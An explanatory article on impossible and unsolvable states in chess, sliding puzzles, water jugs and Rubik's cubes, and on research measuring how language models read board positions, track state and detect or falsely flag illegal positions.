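# How Language Models Handle Impossible States in Games and Puzzles

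## What makes a state impossible

An impossible state is a described situation in a game or puzzle that the rules exclude, such as a chessboard with two white kings or a poker deal in which two hands contain the ace of spades. A user may give one to a language model, the type of text-producing program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by mistake or as a test. The model may also start from a valid position and, while working towards an answer, write down a later position that could not have followed from it. In either case, the model may report the error, or it may carry on and recommend a move from the impossible position.

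Games and puzzles suit research on impossible states because their rules are exact. Anyone can check whether a Sudoku row contains two sevens, whereas two doctors may disagree about whether a medical history contradicts itself. Researchers can often prove that a state is impossible before showing it to a model. Most of the direct evidence concerns chess positions and puzzles without a solution; researchers have studied duplicated cards much less.

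### States, moves and the text a model receives

A state is a complete description of a game or puzzle at one moment. In chess, it includes where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, and certain rights that depend on earlier moves. For example, a player may castle (move the king and a rook together in one turn) only if neither piece has moved, so two boards that look identical can be different states.

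*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) defines nine puzzles using the same five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the state after each action, a test V of whether an action is legal in a given state, and a set of goal states G. A sequence of actions solves the puzzle if every action passes V in the state where it occurs and the last state belongs to G. In the Tower of Hanoi, which has a stack of disks and three pegs, an action moves the top disk from one peg to another. V rejects any move that puts a larger disk on a smaller one. G contains only the state in which the whole stack is on the third peg.

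A language model usually receives a state as text. For chess the standard form is Forsyth–Edwards Notation, or FEN, which packs a position into one line:

`4k3/8/8/8/8/8/4P3/4K2R w K - 0 40`

The line has six fields, separated by spaces. The longest field lists the eight ranks (rows) from Black's side of the board to White's, with a slash between ranks. Capital letters stand for white pieces, small letters for black ones, and digits for runs of empty squares. So `4k3` means four empty squares, the black king, and three more empty squares, which puts the king on e8. Five empty ranks follow. White has a pawn on e2, the king on e1 and a rook on h1. The `w` means White is to move, and the `K` means White may still castle with the h1 rook. The dash means no pawn has just advanced two squares, which could allow a special capture called *en passant*. The `0` counts the half-moves (turns by either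 player) since the last capture or pawn move, and `40` is the current move number.

### Where the fault can lie

Small changes to this line produce quite different faults. If `4k3` becomes `5k3`, the top rank has nine squares. The text is then malformed and describes no chessboard, so there is no position to judge as legal or illegal. Adding up the squares in each rank is enough to find the error.

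If the `P` becomes a `K`, the text is well formed but White has two kings. This is a constraint violation, a fault visible in the state itself. Under the Laws of Chess of the international federation, FIDE (2022), White starts with one king, no player may capture a king, and a pawn that reaches the far rank becomes a queen, rook, bishop or knight, so White has exactly one king throughout the game. A repeated card in a deal from a single 52-card pack and a repeated digit in a Sudoku row are also constraint violations.

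Other chess positions pass every count of this kind and still could not occur. In one example, every piece is on its home square except White's c1 bishop, which is on f4. Each side has the right number of every piece. But a bishop can leave c1 only through b2 or d2, and white pawns occupy both squares. Those pawns have never moved, because pawns cannot move backwards, and a bishop cannot jump over them. The bishop on f4 cannot be a promoted pawn either, because all eight white pawns are still on the board. No legal game can reach this position, so it is an unreachable state.

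A single digit can make a position unreachable. Suppose the half-move counter in the example string is `3` instead of `0`. None of White's remaining pieces has ever moved, since White can still castle with the king and rook, and the pawn is still on e2. Yet by move 40 White has made 39 moves, so the piece White moved last must have left the board. Black must have captured it on the turn just before this one, and a capture resets the counter to zero. With the counter at 3, the position has no possible history, though the board looks the same.

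Under FIDE's Laws, a position is illegal when "it cannot have been reached by any series of legal ...", which covers both the two-king board and the trapped bishop. The difference between them matters for testing a model because they require different work. Counting kings takes one pass over the text, while ruling out the bishop on f4 requires reasoning about moves that the text does not record.

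An unsolvable instance has a valid starting state but a goal that no sequence of permitted actions can reach. Suppose the task is to measure exactly 3 litres using a tap and two empty jugs that hold 4 and 6 litres. The permitted actions are filling a jug, emptying it, or pouring from one into the other until the first is empty or the second is full. Both jugs start with an even number of litres. Filling and emptying leave even amounts, and a pour transfers either everything in one jug or the free space in the other, which are both even too, so neither jug can ever hold 3 litres. The general condition for solvability, as Utsho and colleagues give it, is that the target amount must not exceed the capacity of the larger jug and must be a multiple of the greatest common divisor of the two capacities.

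In some puzzles, an arrangement is unsolvable exactly when it cannot be reached from the solved state. The classic example is the 15-puzzle, a tray of fifteen numbered sliding tiles with one gap. From the 1890s the puzzle-maker Sam Loyd offered $1,000 to anyone who could start with tiles 14 and 15 exchanged and slide everything back into order. Conrad's *The 15-Puzzle (and Rubik's Cube)* proves that this is impossible. Every slide swaps the gap with one tile. The gap begins and ends in the same corner, so it moves up as often as down and left as often as right, which makes the total number of swaps even. Exchanging only 14 and 15 takes one swap, an odd number. Whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps is called its parity, and no rearrangement can have both parities. Because every slide can be undone, an arrangement that cannot be solved also cannot be reached from the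 solved tray. The same reasoning does not apply to chess, because captures and pawn moves cannot be undone.

The faults described so far are present in the model's input, but a contradiction can also enter through the model's own steps when the input is valid. Utsho and colleagues list this among their failure modes as state inconsistency, where "intermediate states contradict prior steps". Suppose a model is working with jugs of 3 and 5 litres, and has 2 litres in the small one and 5 in the large one. It pours from large to small. Only one litre fits, so the correct result is 3 and 4. If the model writes 3 and 5, it has added a litre of water. Both jugs can be full, so 3 and 5 is a possible state, and the error can be found only by comparing it with the previous state. A checker therefore has to replay the moves. The Tower of Hanoi checker in the same paper does this by keeping its own record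 of the pegs and rejecting any move that names a disk which is not on top.

### A cube with one twisted corner

A Rubik's Cube can look right and still be in an impossible state. A standard cube has 8 corner pieces with three stickers each, 12 edge pieces with two, and 6 centres with one, which stay fixed relative to one another. That makes 54 stickers, nine in each of six colours. Suppose someone removes one corner from a solved cube, rotates it by a third of a turn and puts it back. This only rearranges the stickers on that corner, so there are still nine of each colour. Every piece is genuine and in its proper place, but no sequence of turns will solve the cube.

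The proof uses a number for the twist of each corner. Bonzio, Loi and Peruzzi (2016), in *The First Law of Cubology for the Rubik's Revenge*, hold the cube with its white face on top and its yellow face underneath. Every corner has exactly one white or yellow sticker. They number that sticker 0 and the other two 1 and 2, clockwise around the piece. A corner's twist is the number on whichever of its stickers is on the top or bottom of the cube. Each edge similarly gets a flip of 0 or 1. In a solved cube, every twist and flip is 0.

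Three quantities then survive every legal turn:

- the sum of the eight corner twists, modulo 3 (that is, the remainder after division by 3);
- the sum of the twelve edge flips, modulo 2;
- the match between two parities: the rearrangement of the corners and the rearrangement of the edges are either both even or both odd.

Simon Fraser University's *The Fundamental Theorem of Cubology* works through an anticlockwise quarter turn of the right-hand face of a Rubik's Cube. The turn adds 1, 2, 2 and 1 to the twists of the four corners it moves, a total of 6, so the sum of all the corner twists keeps the same remainder on division by 3. In the university's labelling, the turn also flips four edges, so it doesn't change whether the number of flipped edges is odd or even. It moves four corners in one cycle and four edges in another. Each cycle amounts to three swaps, so the corner and edge parities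 both change and still match. The amount a turn adds to a twist or flip depends on the place a piece leaves, not on which piece is there, so the same sums hold on a scrambled cube. The other five faces give the same result.

A cube with a single twisted corner cannot be solved. That corner has a twist of 1 or 2 and every other corner has 0, so the sum is 1 or 2. A solved cube has a sum of 0, and no turn changes the sum's remainder when divided by 3. For similar reasons, no sequence of turns can flip a single edge. Turns also cannot swap two corners and leave everything else alone, since that would make the corner rearrangement odd and the edge rearrangement even.

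A Rubik's Cube that is taken apart and reassembled at random has a 1 in 12 chance of being solvable. There are 8! ways to place the corners and 12! ways to place the edges, with 3⁸ combinations of corner twists and 2¹² of edge flips. For any setting of seven corners, the eighth can be twisted in three ways, and exactly one of them makes the sum of the twists a multiple of 3, so a third of the reassemblies pass the corner test. By the same reasoning, half pass the edge test. Half also have corner and edge arrangements with matching parities. These conditions are independent, so the fraction of reassemblies that meet all three is 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12.

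The argument so far proves only that at most one reassembled cube in twelve is solvable. For the fraction to be exactly one in twelve, every cube that passes the three tests must be solvable. Simon Fraser University outlines a constructive argument that this is so. If both parities are odd, one quarter turn makes them even. Any even rearrangement is a combination of three-piece cycles, and known move sequences cycle three corners or three edges, so every piece can be returned to its original position. The remaining twists can then be cancelled in opposite pairs or in threes, and the remaining flips in pairs. Out of about 5.2 × 10²⁰ ways to assemble a cube, 43,252,003,274,489,856,000 are solvable. The mathematician Bandelow proved the result a few years after the toy appeared and named it the first law of cubology.

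Such laws differ from one puzzle to the next. For the 4×4×4 cube (the Rubik's Revenge), Bonzio and colleagues found that the corner-twist rule still holds but that corner and edge parity no longer have to match. In their idealised version, where a single edge can be inserted in either orientation, one random assembly in 12,288 is solvable. Applying the ordinary cube's rules to the larger one would mean rejecting some solvable cubes and accepting some unsolvable ones.

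### How to score a test

When a researcher shows a model both impossible and valid states, the detection rate is the share of impossible states that the model flags as faulty, and the false-alarm rate is the share of valid states that it flags. The same rates apply to unsolvable puzzles, with solvable puzzles taking the place of valid states.

Test designers also have to decide how much help to give the model. In a prompted check, they tell it to look for illegal or unsolvable inputs. In unprompted detection, they give it an ordinary request, such as finding White's best move, and the model has to point out the problem without being told to look for one. The counts in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

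| Invented case | Impossible states flagged (of 100) | Valid states flagged (of 100) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct verdicts (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything impossible | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| Never objects | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| A model, prompted check | 80 | 10 | 80% | 10% | 170 |
| The same model, unprompted | 15 | 1 | 15% | 1% | 114 |

A program that calls every state impossible would get a perfect score on a test made up only of two-king boards and twisted cubes, beating any real model without reading them. It would also wrongly flag every valid state. A program that objects to a random 60% of inputs does no better, since it will flag about 60% of the impossible states (its detection rate) and about 60% of the valid ones (its false-alarm rate). The gap between the two rates shows skill, so a detection rate means little without a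 false-alarm rate. The later results on illegal chess positions need to be read with both rates in mind.

The usefulness of a model's warnings also depends on what share of its inputs are impossible. Tests often contain equal numbers of valid and impossible items, but people who paste in chess positions from their own games will mostly paste in legal ones. If the prompted model from the table checked 10,000 positions, of which 100 were impossible, it would correctly flag 80 of those and wrongly flag 990 of the 9,900 valid positions. Only about 7.5% of its 1,070 warnings would be right, so a false-alarm rate that looks small in a balanced test can make the warnings close to useless in practice.

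The two lower rows concern the same invented model, and the gap between them could have more than one cause. The model may not have checked for a fault when nobody asked it to. It may also have detected the second king but had no way to report it, because the answer format accepted only a chess move. An unprompted test needs an answer format that lets the model report a fault, and a rule for what counts as a report. A model that calls the twisted cube unsolvable because it has "too many red stickers" has reached the right verdict for a false reason, and a strict marker would require it to name the actual fault.

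The program that marks the answers can raise false alarms too. In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) trained image generators, rather than language models, on pictures of chessboards and playing cards. They then used automatic checkers to find impossible pictures in the output, having calibrated the checkers to flag none of the genuine pictures. The chessboard checker rejected 71% of one standard generator's pictures, and the calibration is a good reason to attribute that figure to the generator's errors rather than to false alarms. The calibration is less informative about faults the checker missed, so the true share of impossible boards could be higher.

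Valid items need as much care as impossible ones, because a state can be impossible even if nobody has found anything wrong with it. The safest approach is to use states reached by legal moves, such as a chess position from a recorded game or a solved cube scrambled by turning its faces. The researcher can then twist one corner of the scrambled cube to make an impossible counterpart. Both cubes have nine stickers of every colour, so a model that only counts stickers will give the same answer to both.

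## How a model reads a position and keeps track of it

A language model can flag a second white king only if it has worked out from the text that there are two. When the position is given as a FEN string, a program splits the line into tokens, and the model has to turn those tokens into pieces on squares and compare squares that lie far apart in the text. If moves follow, it also has to update the board after each one. The model need not do these things in strict order, but an error in any of them can make it miss a real fault or report one that isn't there.

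### From characters to squares

A tokeniser is a program that splits text into tokens, which range from single characters to whole words. General-purpose tokenisers base their tokens on ordinary writing, so the token boundaries in a FEN string may not fall between squares. One token may cover two pieces and a digit, and the model must have learned what that token contains before it can count anything. Researchers who train a model from scratch can avoid this problem. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) gave each of the 64 squares its own token.

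FEN does not name the square a piece stands on, so a reader has to work it out by adding up everything before the piece in its rank. Losing one digit shifts every later piece in that rank. Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on *ChessQA*, a set of chess questions for language models. In one position, the sixth rank was `p2bp1Np`, which puts a white knight on g6. GPT-5 placed the knight on f6, where it would stand if the `1` were missing. The question asked for skewers, in which a piece attacks a valuable enemy piece with a less valuable one behind it on the same line. The correct answer was Black's queen on f7 attacking the knight on g6, with a pawn behind it on h5. GPT-5 reasoned correctly from its misread board and answered that the queen attacked a knight on f6, with a pawn behind it on f4.

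In another of the paper's examples, GPT-5 listed black rooks on b4 and c4 and recommended taking White's queen on c3 with the c4 rook. The rank reads `1rp1P2P`, so Black has a rook on b4 and a pawn on c4, and a pawn cannot capture straight ahead. Wen and colleagues classify this answer as sound analysis followed by a wrong final move, but the error seems to have begun earlier, when GPT-5 read the pawn as a rook. A model that lists a king that isn't on the board may report a legal position as illegal, as some models did with rotated boards (the next section gives the results).

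After placing every piece correctly, a model still has to work out how the pieces relate to one another. The squares e1 and e2 are adjacent on the board, but several characters can separate them in FEN. To see whether a black rook on e8 gives check to a king on e1, the model must find the e-file square in all eight ranks, counting from the start of each. To check a castling right for White, it has to compare a letter in the third field with the king's and rook's squares at the end of the first. A model that fails at this step can list every piece correctly and still miss a blocked path, a check, or a castling right that is invalid because the rook is no longer on its square.

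Updating can go wrong in more ways, because one move may change several fields. Suppose White castles in the example position from the previous section. Many chess programs write a move as its starting square followed by its destination, so this one is `e1g1`. That includes only the king's squares, so the model has to know from the rules that the rook also moves from h1 to f1. The faulty results below are invented examples of possible errors.

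| Update | Resulting FEN |
|---|---|
| Starting position | `4k3/8/8/8/8/8/4P3/4K2R w K - 0 40` |
| Correct | `4k3/8/8/8/8/8/4P3/5RK1 b - - 1 40` |
| Rook left on h1 | `4k3/8/8/8/8/8/4P3/6KR b - - 1 40` |
| Old king not removed | `4k3/8/8/8/8/8/4P3/4KRK1 b - - 1 40` |

With the rook left on h1, the position looks ordinary and all the piece counts are valid. As with the extra litre of water in the previous section, the error can be detected only by comparing the position with the one before it. In the last line White has two kings, a constraint violation that the model introduced itself after being given a legal position and a legal move.

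### Scores on legal positions

Wen and colleagues wrote 3,500 questions, of which 1,100 test whether a model can read and update positions. These "structural" questions are divided into eleven tasks of 100 questions each. In one task, the model must list all the pieces and their squares. In others, it must give the legal moves of one piece or a whole side, the piece giving check, or the squares that a given piece attacks or protects. In the three tracking tasks, the model receives a FEN and a sequence of 1–5, 6–10 or 11–15 half-moves, and must write the exact FEN that results. The sequences come from recorded games and start after the first 30 half-moves.

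Marking is all-or-nothing, so a model that finds 34 of 35 legal moves scores zero on that question. In the tracking tasks the whole string has to match, so a model that castled correctly in the example above but left the half-move counter at `0` would fail even though every piece was on the right square.

GPT-5 with reasoning mode on scored 97% on the structural questions without a chess program or any other tool. Wen and colleagues report accuracy only for the whole category, so the result does not show how performance changes between 5 and 15 half-moves. A score of 97% means about 33 wrong answers. Even if all of them were among the 300 tracking questions, GPT-5 got about 89% of those right. If all were among the 100 longest sequences, its accuracy there could be as low as 67%. Much longer sequences may be harder, and Wen and colleagues cite failures to reconstruct positions over long games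 in an earlier benchmark, PGN2FEN.

Some of the 33 may be due to the answer key rather than the model. A piece is pinned when moving it off a line would expose its own king. For questions about the squares a piece attacks or protects, the answer key lists no squares for a pinned piece. But a rook pinned along a file can still move up and down that file, and may be able to capture the piece that pins it, so a model that applied the rules of chess correctly could be marked wrong.

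Models scored much higher when they wrote out intermediate steps. Across all five categories, which also include tactics and the evaluation of positions, turning reasoning on raised GPT-5's accuracy by about 35 percentage points, to 79.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 gained about 10 points and DeepSeek V3.1 about 17. The average gain across the models tested with and without reasoning was 14.7 points. These scores depend on chess skill as well as reading, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better reading.

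A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of misreading. Wen and colleagues added a plain list of pieces and their squares to the questions, which removes most of the need to decode FEN. Claude 3.5 Haiku's overall accuracy rose from 14.5% to 23.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 24.1% to 31.0%. A model could now copy the answer to one task, which is to produce such a list, but that task makes up only 2.9% of the benchmark, so at least four points of each gain came from other questions. Both models still scored low with the list, so misreading was one of several problems.

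Every position in ChessQA comes from a real game or puzzle, so the benchmark can't measure how often models detect impossible states. GPT-5 did make a related error, sometimes answering that a question had no solution when it had one.

### Illegal moves and unreadable replies

A model can make an illegal move without having lost track of the board. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had language models play whole games as Black against an opponent that moved at random. On each turn, a model could ask for the current board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. A separate program kept the state, so the model saw no record of earlier turns. Any illegal move must therefore have come from misreading the current board, misapplying a rule, or failing to use the list, rather than from an error in updating the board between turns.

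Kolasani and colleagues separate two kinds of failed reply. In the first, the program cannot find a valid command in the text, often because the model has written a long commentary instead. In the second, the command is well formed but the move is illegal. Across models, they counted an average of 122.7 unreadable replies and 74.9 illegal moves per 1,000 moves. More than three in five failed replies were therefore unreadable, and it would be wrong to count those as chess errors.

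The model made some illegal moves even after it had requested the list of legal moves and had it in context. The paper attributes these moves to hallucination and gives no separate count of them. They are weak evidence about whether the model knows the rules, since it could have chosen a legal move by copying one from the list.

Illegal moves can also have different causes, which a simple count doesn't show. In one rejection message in the paper, the program refuses the move `b6c5` for Black when a white knight is on b6, which suggests that the model misread the board. In another, it refuses `d5e4`, a diagonal move by a black pawn onto an empty square. Pawns move diagonally only when they capture, so the model could have misread the board and put a white piece on e4, or it could have been wrong about how pawns move.

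The statistics on unfinished games are harder to interpret. Of 76 models, 54 had at least one game that ended abnormally. The most common reason, at 65%, was "too many wrong actions", which covers both unreadable replies and illegal moves, so it is unclear which of the two ended a given game.

An experiment with pairs of models suggests that formatting problems contributed heavily to at least one model's failures. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lost 58% of its 31 games against the random opponent through failures of this kind. Kolasani and colleagues then had it propose moves alongside copies of GPT-4.1 Mini, while another GPT-4.1 model combined the proposals into a single reply. With this setup, every game reached a natural end, and the score rose from 32.3% to 62.9%, counting a draw as half a win. R1 seems to have been better at choosing moves than at submitting them. But the combining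 model may also have discarded illegal proposals, so the experiment does not rule out errors in reading the position.

The format of the board can also affect how well a model plays. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its low reasoning setting, scored 73.3% against the random opponent when the program showed the board in chess symbols, 88.3% with a grid of letters, and 95.0% with FEN. Grok 3 Mini scored between 61.7% and 63.3% with all three. FEN also lists castling rights, which the other two formats leave out, so o4-mini's improvement may come from extra information as well as easier reading. Each score is based on only 30 games.

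Among models that scored above zero, failures to follow the instructions ended 24.4% of reasoning models' games and 71.9% of other models' games. The strongest entrant, o3 at its medium setting, won all 48 of its games. All the models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released several newer generations, so these rates are not estimates of how often a current model plays an illegal move.

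### What small chess models learn from moves alone

Tests like these show what a model writes, but not whether it has anything like an internal representation of the board. To study that, researchers have trained small models only on game records, which lets them control all the training data.

In 2021 Toshniwal and colleagues trained models with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 15,000, 50,000 or 200,000 chess games. The training text contained only moves, such as `e2e4 e7e5 g1f3`. To test a model, they gave it the first 51 to 100 moves of an unseen game and the starting square of the next move, and the model had to supply the destination. Suppose the prompt ends with `f1`, where White has a bishop. If the model answers `g1`, it has probably lost track of which piece is on f1, because a bishop cannot move sideways. If it answers `g2`, which the bishop could reach if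 a white pawn weren't there, it has probably lost track of the pawn.

The table gives the share of legal answers and the number of each main type of error in 1,000 prompts.

| Games in training | Legal answers | Wrong kind of move for the piece | Path blocked | Own king left in check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 168 | 48 | 40 |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 1 | 10 | 12 |

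With more data, the models almost stopped confusing one piece with another. Errors involving blocked paths and exposed kings declined more slowly. A model can tell what stands on f1 by following one piece through the game, but to tell whether a move exposes the king, it has to combine the positions of several pieces.

When the prompt named a piece other than the king, the best model left its king in check in none of the 835 cases where the king was not already in check, but in 7 of the 26 where it was. Toshniwal and colleagues also tried prompts that named a randomly chosen movable piece instead of the one the player had moved. Legal answers fell to 91.9%, and when the king was in check and the prompt named another piece, the model got 16 of 33 wrong. They suggest that the model may partly imitate the moves people tend to play instead of having learned a general procedure for avoiding check.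 If so, it would make more errors when prompted for moves that people seldom play.

They also tested more directly whether the model tracked where the pieces were. In one version of the training text, they inserted the letter of the moving piece before 15% of the moves. After training, they could add `N` to the moves of an unfinished game to prompt the model for a knight's square. When the letter matched the kind of piece that moved next in the actual game, the model trained on 200,000 games always named the square of a piece of that kind that could legally move. For other kinds, it did so 99.6% of the time.

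This tracking depends on access to the whole game. Limiting the model to the last 50 tokens, or 25 half-moves, lowered its share of legal answers from 97.7% to 95.8% with the largest training set and from 92.9% to 86.0% with the middle one. If a rook last moved 40 half-moves ago, that move is outside the window, and the model has to infer the rook's position from later moves.

### Othello-GPT and its internal board

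In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A record of the game gives only the tile where each new disc went, so a reader has to work out which discs changed colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million such records, made up of random legal moves. The model never saw a board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained on a much smaller set of championship games predicted an illegal move 5.17% of the time. To check that the model had not memorised games, the researchers trained another version without the quarter of possible games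 that open on the tile C5, and its error rate was 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then looked for the board inside the network. As a network processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. They trained a much smaller network, called a probe, to read the activations and label each tile black, white or empty. At the seventh of the eight layers, the probe mislabeled 1.7% of tiles. A probe trained the same way on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT mislabeled 26.2%. The probe was therefore probably not working out the board by itself from traces of the moves, since it should then have done well on both networks.

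Simpler, linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, were wrong about at least 20% of tiles, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network did not encode the board linearly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that it does, but that it labels a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. To see why the linear probes failed, let *m* be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let *t* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when *m* × *t* = +1. A linear probe can add *m* and *t* but cannot multiply them, so it could not recover the colour.

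A probe can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it. Li and colleagues therefore edited the internal board and watched what happened to the predicted moves. They chose a target board that differed from the real one in a single tile, such as a white disc turned black. They then held the probe fixed and adjusted the activations *x* in small steps until the probe read the target board:

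*x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*

*L* measures the mismatch between the board the probe reads and the target board, and α sets the step size. Later layers also draw on the unedited record of earlier moves and partly undo the change, so the researchers repeated the edit at each layer up to the last. If the network uses the internal board, its predictions should fit the target board after these edits. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that they did, and treats the result as confirmation that the internal board helps cause the model's moves.

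The edited board always contradicts the game that the model has just read, and it can also be a board that no legal game reaches. For example, Black's first move flips exactly one disc, so it always leaves four black discs and one white. Flipping any one of the five changes the count to three to two or five to zero, which no legal game has at that point. Othello-GPT will still produce a move from such a board. Its vocabulary consists of the 60 tiles on which players can place discs, so it has no token for signaling an error.

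*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) takes these experiments as strong evidence that a language model can keep an up-to-date representation of a changing situation. That seems right for small models trained on legal games, but they may not rely on this representation alone. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* found hints that Othello-GPT uses more than one mechanism to predict legal moves near the end of a game.

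The implications for general models are less clear. Othello-GPT learned from millions of records of legal Othello games, so its training never rewarded it for checking whether a board was possible. A general model has trained on chess games and much other text, including mistaken and invented positions, and it often receives a position in FEN instead of the moves that led to it. It can also write that a position is illegal. If it recommends a move on a board with two white kings, the answer alone does not show whether it failed to detect the second king or detected it and recommended a move anyway. Probing the model's activations for both kings could help distinguish these cases.

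## Illegal chess positions: detection and false alarms

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models notice illegal chess positions by asking each of six models to evaluate 500 of them. According to the November 2026 revision, the best model rejected 96.0% of the positions and the worst rejected 44.2%. The models also rejected many legal positions, often citing a second king that was not on the board.

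### The test and its results

Hu and colleagues generated the illegal positions in six patterns, including boards with two white kings and boards with a white pawn on the first rank. Each model received a position as a FEN string and had to fill in three fields: White's advantage in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), White's probability of winning, and an error message.

Hu and colleagues instructed the models to validate the FEN before evaluating it, and listed faults to look for: several kings of one colour, pawns on the first or eighth rank, impossible castling rights, an invalid *en passant* square, or any other violation. If the position was illegal, the models had to return null, meaning "no value", for both numbers and describe the violation in the error message. Hu and colleagues counted a null score as a rejection and any number as a failure, even if the error message named a fault.

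| Model | Rejected (of 500) | Gave a score | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 480 | 20 | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 450 | 50 | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 396 | 104 | 79.2% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 370 | 89 | 74.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 278 | 222 | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 221 | 279 | 44.2% |

Kimi's other 41 calls failed because of limits on the number of requests. It rejected 80.6% of the 459 positions it answered.

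One of the illegal positions has a white pawn on g1, and the instructions had told all the models to look for pawns on the first rank. White pawns start on the second rank and only move forward, so none can ever be there. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the position and gave that reason. Four other models returned scores, and the call to Kimi failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the game level, GPT-5.1 put White 250 centipawns ahead, and Grok 4.1 Fast put White 950 ahead, slightly more than the value of a queen. DeepSeek Chat gave White 10,000 centipawns and a 100% chance of winning, with no error message.

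Stockfish, the chess program Hu and colleagues used as their reference for legal positions, also scored this board, at +511. There is no correct value to compare these scores with, because the rules of chess do not determine who is winning a game that cannot happen.

Models that evaluated legal positions well were not always the best at rejecting illegal ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked fifth of the six in agreement with Stockfish but first in rejecting illegal positions, while DeepSeek Chat ranked fourth in agreement and last in rejections. The first version of the paper suggested that differences in safety training were the likely cause. The revision drops that explanation and says the data do not identify the cause, which could be later-stage training, reasoning settings, or filtering by the companies that run the models.

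### Kings that were not on the board

The false alarms come from another part of the study, which Hu and colleagues designed to test whether a model gives equivalent positions the same score. Pawns move in one direction only, but every other piece moves the same way up and down the board. If a position has no pawns and no castling rights, turning the board by 180 degrees changes the names of the squares and nothing else. This invented example shows the piece field of a FEN string before and after such a turn:

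`4k3/8/8/8/8/8/8/5RK1`

`1KR5/8/8/8/8/8/8/3k4`

The second line is the first one written backwards. White's king has gone from g1 to b8, and Black's from e8 to d1. The white rook is still next to its king, and the two sides have the same chances as before.

Hu and colleagues rotated 500 pawnless positions and gave them to all six models, which produced 3,000 answers. Of these, 1,367 were null, compared with 355 for the same positions before rotation. In 1,324 of the 1,367 null answers, the error message described the position as illegal or impossible, a false-alarm rate of 44.1% across all 3,000 answers. In 818 cases, the stated reason was that one side had more than one king. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, reported white kings on both d1 and e1. Every rotated position has exactly one king of each colour, so all 818 are wrong.

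The models evidently misread the rotated strings, possibly because they expected the kings to be in their usual places. In recorded games, white kings usually stay near the first rank and black kings near the eighth, but in 444 of the 500 rotated positions the white king was on the seventh or eighth rank. A model that relied on the usual pattern might mistake a black king on d1 for a white one, then find another white king at the other end of the board. The instructions may also have contributed, since the first fault they listed was several kings of one colour. Hu and colleagues did not test the models without the list, so it is unclear how much it contributed.

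Some of the other 506 objections may not be false alarms. Hu and colleagues made the pawnless positions by playing random moves from the start of a game and then deleting the pawns. Deleting a pawn is not a chess move, so no game record proves that the resulting position can occur. For example, removing two pawns could leave a white king on e3 in check from black rooks on a3 and e8 at the same time, and no single black move can produce both checks. If the set contains positions like that, a model would be right to object to them.

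Models that accepted a position did not necessarily read it correctly. GPT-5.1 gave ordinary scores (no more than 10,000 centipawns for either side) to both the original and rotated versions of 366 positions, but in 352 of those pairs the scores differed by more than 300 centipawns, the value of a knight or bishop. Across the six models, 1.6% to 10.6% of pairs received ordinary scores within 300 centipawns of each other. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, because 223 of the original positions had castling rights that the rotated versions lacked, but castling rights seldom matter enough to explain gaps this large in nearly every pair.

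### How often a flag is right

These results supply real rates for the calculation in the first section, which assumed that one position in a hundred was illegal. With a detection rate *d*, a false-alarm rate *f* and a share *p* of illegal inputs, the chance that a flag is right is:

P(illegal, given a flag) = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The six models rejected 2,195 of 3,000 illegal positions, so *d*, the share of illegal positions rejected, is 73.2%. On the rotated boards, *f*, the share of legal positions rejected, is 44.1%. If 100 of 10,000 positions were illegal, the models would reject about 73 of them, along with about 4,369 of the 9,900 legal positions. About 1.6% of the 4,442 rejections would be correct.

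Before the check, each position had a 1% chance of being illegal. A flag raises that chance to about 1.7%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 0.5%. If half of all inputs were illegal, as in a balanced test, 62% of flags would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

The rotated boards produce more false alarms than an ordinary user would see. Real games seldom reach a position without pawns, and when they do, the white king is not usually at Black's end of the board. Even before rotation, the models returned null for 11.8% of the pawnless positions. If all of those answers were false alarms, 5.9% of flags would be right.

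Other research suggests that models handle unusual legal positions worse than familiar ones. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) compared models' moves in three sets of 500 legal positions, from familiar to unfamiliar. The unfamiliar positions had far fewer pieces and pawns. In that set, between 57% and 97% of illegal moves, depending on the model, came from positions in which the side to move was in check. But among positions without a check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7% in the middle set to 51.7% in the unfamiliar one. An illegal move is a different error from a false alarm about the position, though a misread board can cause both.

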